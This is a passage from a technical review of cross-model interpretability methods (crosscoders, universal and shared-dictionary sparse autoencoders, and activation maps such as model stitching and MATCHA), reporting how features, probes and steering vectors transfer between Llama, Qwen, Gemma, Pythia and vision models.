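| MATCHA | A map that also works out which layers correspond | Seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Model family and size |

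Only GB-SAE included a model that is not a transformer.

#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder takes two models' activations on the same text, encodes them as one set of feature strengths, and reconstructs both models' activations from that set. Each feature therefore has a single strength and a separate direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and it recovered about 82% of the variance. Despite the title, all the models in the paper are transformers, though GPT-OSS is a mixture of experts.

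The software can use the paired directions to translate steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. It finds the shared features closest to a Llama vector and averages their Qwen directions, weighted by cosine similarity. For example, if the vector has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 with two features, the translation is (0.6d₁ + 0.3d₂)/0.9, where d₁ and d₂ are the features' directions in Qwen. In the published example, a vector that made Llama sycophantic had much the same effect on Qwen after translation. This is encouraging because the vector came from a separate method and no single feature resembled it closely (the highest similarity was 0.38).

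Jiralerspong and Bricken were mainly interested in differences between models. They set aside part of the dictionary, 5% in the main version, for features that help reconstruct the activations of only one of the two models. One of these features controlled how closely Qwen followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one from a comparison of another pair of models controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

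However, most features in the reserved part did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also criticizes the method for putting many shared concepts in that part. The results vary between training runs as well. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared with only two.

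#### Universal autoencoders and a test on a convolutional network

A crosscoder needs both models to compute its features. Thasarathan and colleagues removed this requirement by giving each model its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, the software picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and asks every decoder to reconstruct its own model from that code. The loss is

Σⱼ |xⱼ − Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ))|,

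where i is the chosen model and j runs over all of them. A feature that only one model can detect does little to reduce this loss, so training favours shared ones.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on three vision transformers: an ImageNet classifier, DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and SigLIP (trained on images with captions). More than 1,000 of its 6,144 features were active about equally often in all three models. But only 23–38% of the features closely matched one from an autoencoder trained on a single model. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Some of the mismatch may be due to randomness, since Wang and colleagues found that the features of two autoencoders trained separately on the same model also differ.

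Zhu and Luo's GB-SAE uses one dictionary shared by all models and a private one for each model. It first converts all activations to vectors of 768 entries with a fixed random projection. A shared encoder then computes the features, and learned gates divide them between the shared and private dictionaries.

On three vision transformers, GB-SAE recovered 60% of the variance in activations, and 54% with the shared dictionary alone. An ordinary autoencoder for each model recovered 71%. When ConvNeXt replaced SigLIP, GB-SAE recovered 63% in total and about 58% with the shared dictionary alone. ConvNeXt had the highest figures of the three models, 66% and 63%, so it was no harder to reconstruct than the transformers.

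Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with 20% for the universal autoencoder, but these figures measure different things. The 20% is for predicting one model's activations from another's. GB-SAE reconstructs each model's activations from those same activations, which is easier. A shared dictionary could do this well even if each model used different entries.

A better test of agreement takes one model's reconstruction of an image and searches for the same image among another model's reconstructions. In the version with all four models, the right image ranked first out of 5,000 in 3% of searches and in the top 50 in 21%, compared with 0.02% and 1% by chance. The convolutional network and the transformers therefore share some features, but the common dictionary loses most of the detail needed to tell images apart.

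#### Maps between models

A map between two models' activations makes it possible to reuse a dictionary that already exists. In the rotation example, the map is the rotation itself, and applying it to the dictionary makes the dictionary work again. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned two maps for each pair of models, one from small to large and one back:

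h_large ≈ h_small P + p,  h_small ≈ h_large Q + q.

To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, the software converts the large model's activations with the second map, applies the autoencoder, and converts the result back with the first map. These steps can be combined into a new set of encoder and decoder weights, so the maps add no computation once those weights are calculated.

For Gemma 2, the converted dictionary left 42% of the variance in the 9-billion-parameter model unexplained, compared with 21% for a properly trained dictionary. Part of the loss is unavoidable because a smaller model's vectors have fewer entries. Pythia-70M's have 512 and Pythia-160M's have 768, so a dictionary converted from the smaller model to the larger leaves at least a third of the larger model's dimensions unrepresented.

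The converted dictionary is more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used for the map. Probes also transferred well. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Chen and colleagues paired only models from the same family trained on the same data, so their results concern differences in size, not architecture.

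Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested maps between model families. Their method, MATCHA, maps all the layers at once. For each layer of the target model, it computes a weighted mix of the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, then converts the mix to the target's activation space. Training used only about 1,000 conversations and the activations at the last token of each prompt.

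Across 42 pairings of seven models, each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and the maps were worse when each target layer was limited to one. On one retrieval measure for models of similar size, MATCHA scored 0.83, against 0.73 for a version that paired layers by relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues also used the maps to transfer a hallucination detector and a steering intervention, and both worked better than they did with earlier methods.

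All seven models are transformers. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M would be a good pair for testing such maps across architectures, because they share a tokenizer, training data and vector length, and Wang and colleagues have already shown roughly which of their layers correspond.
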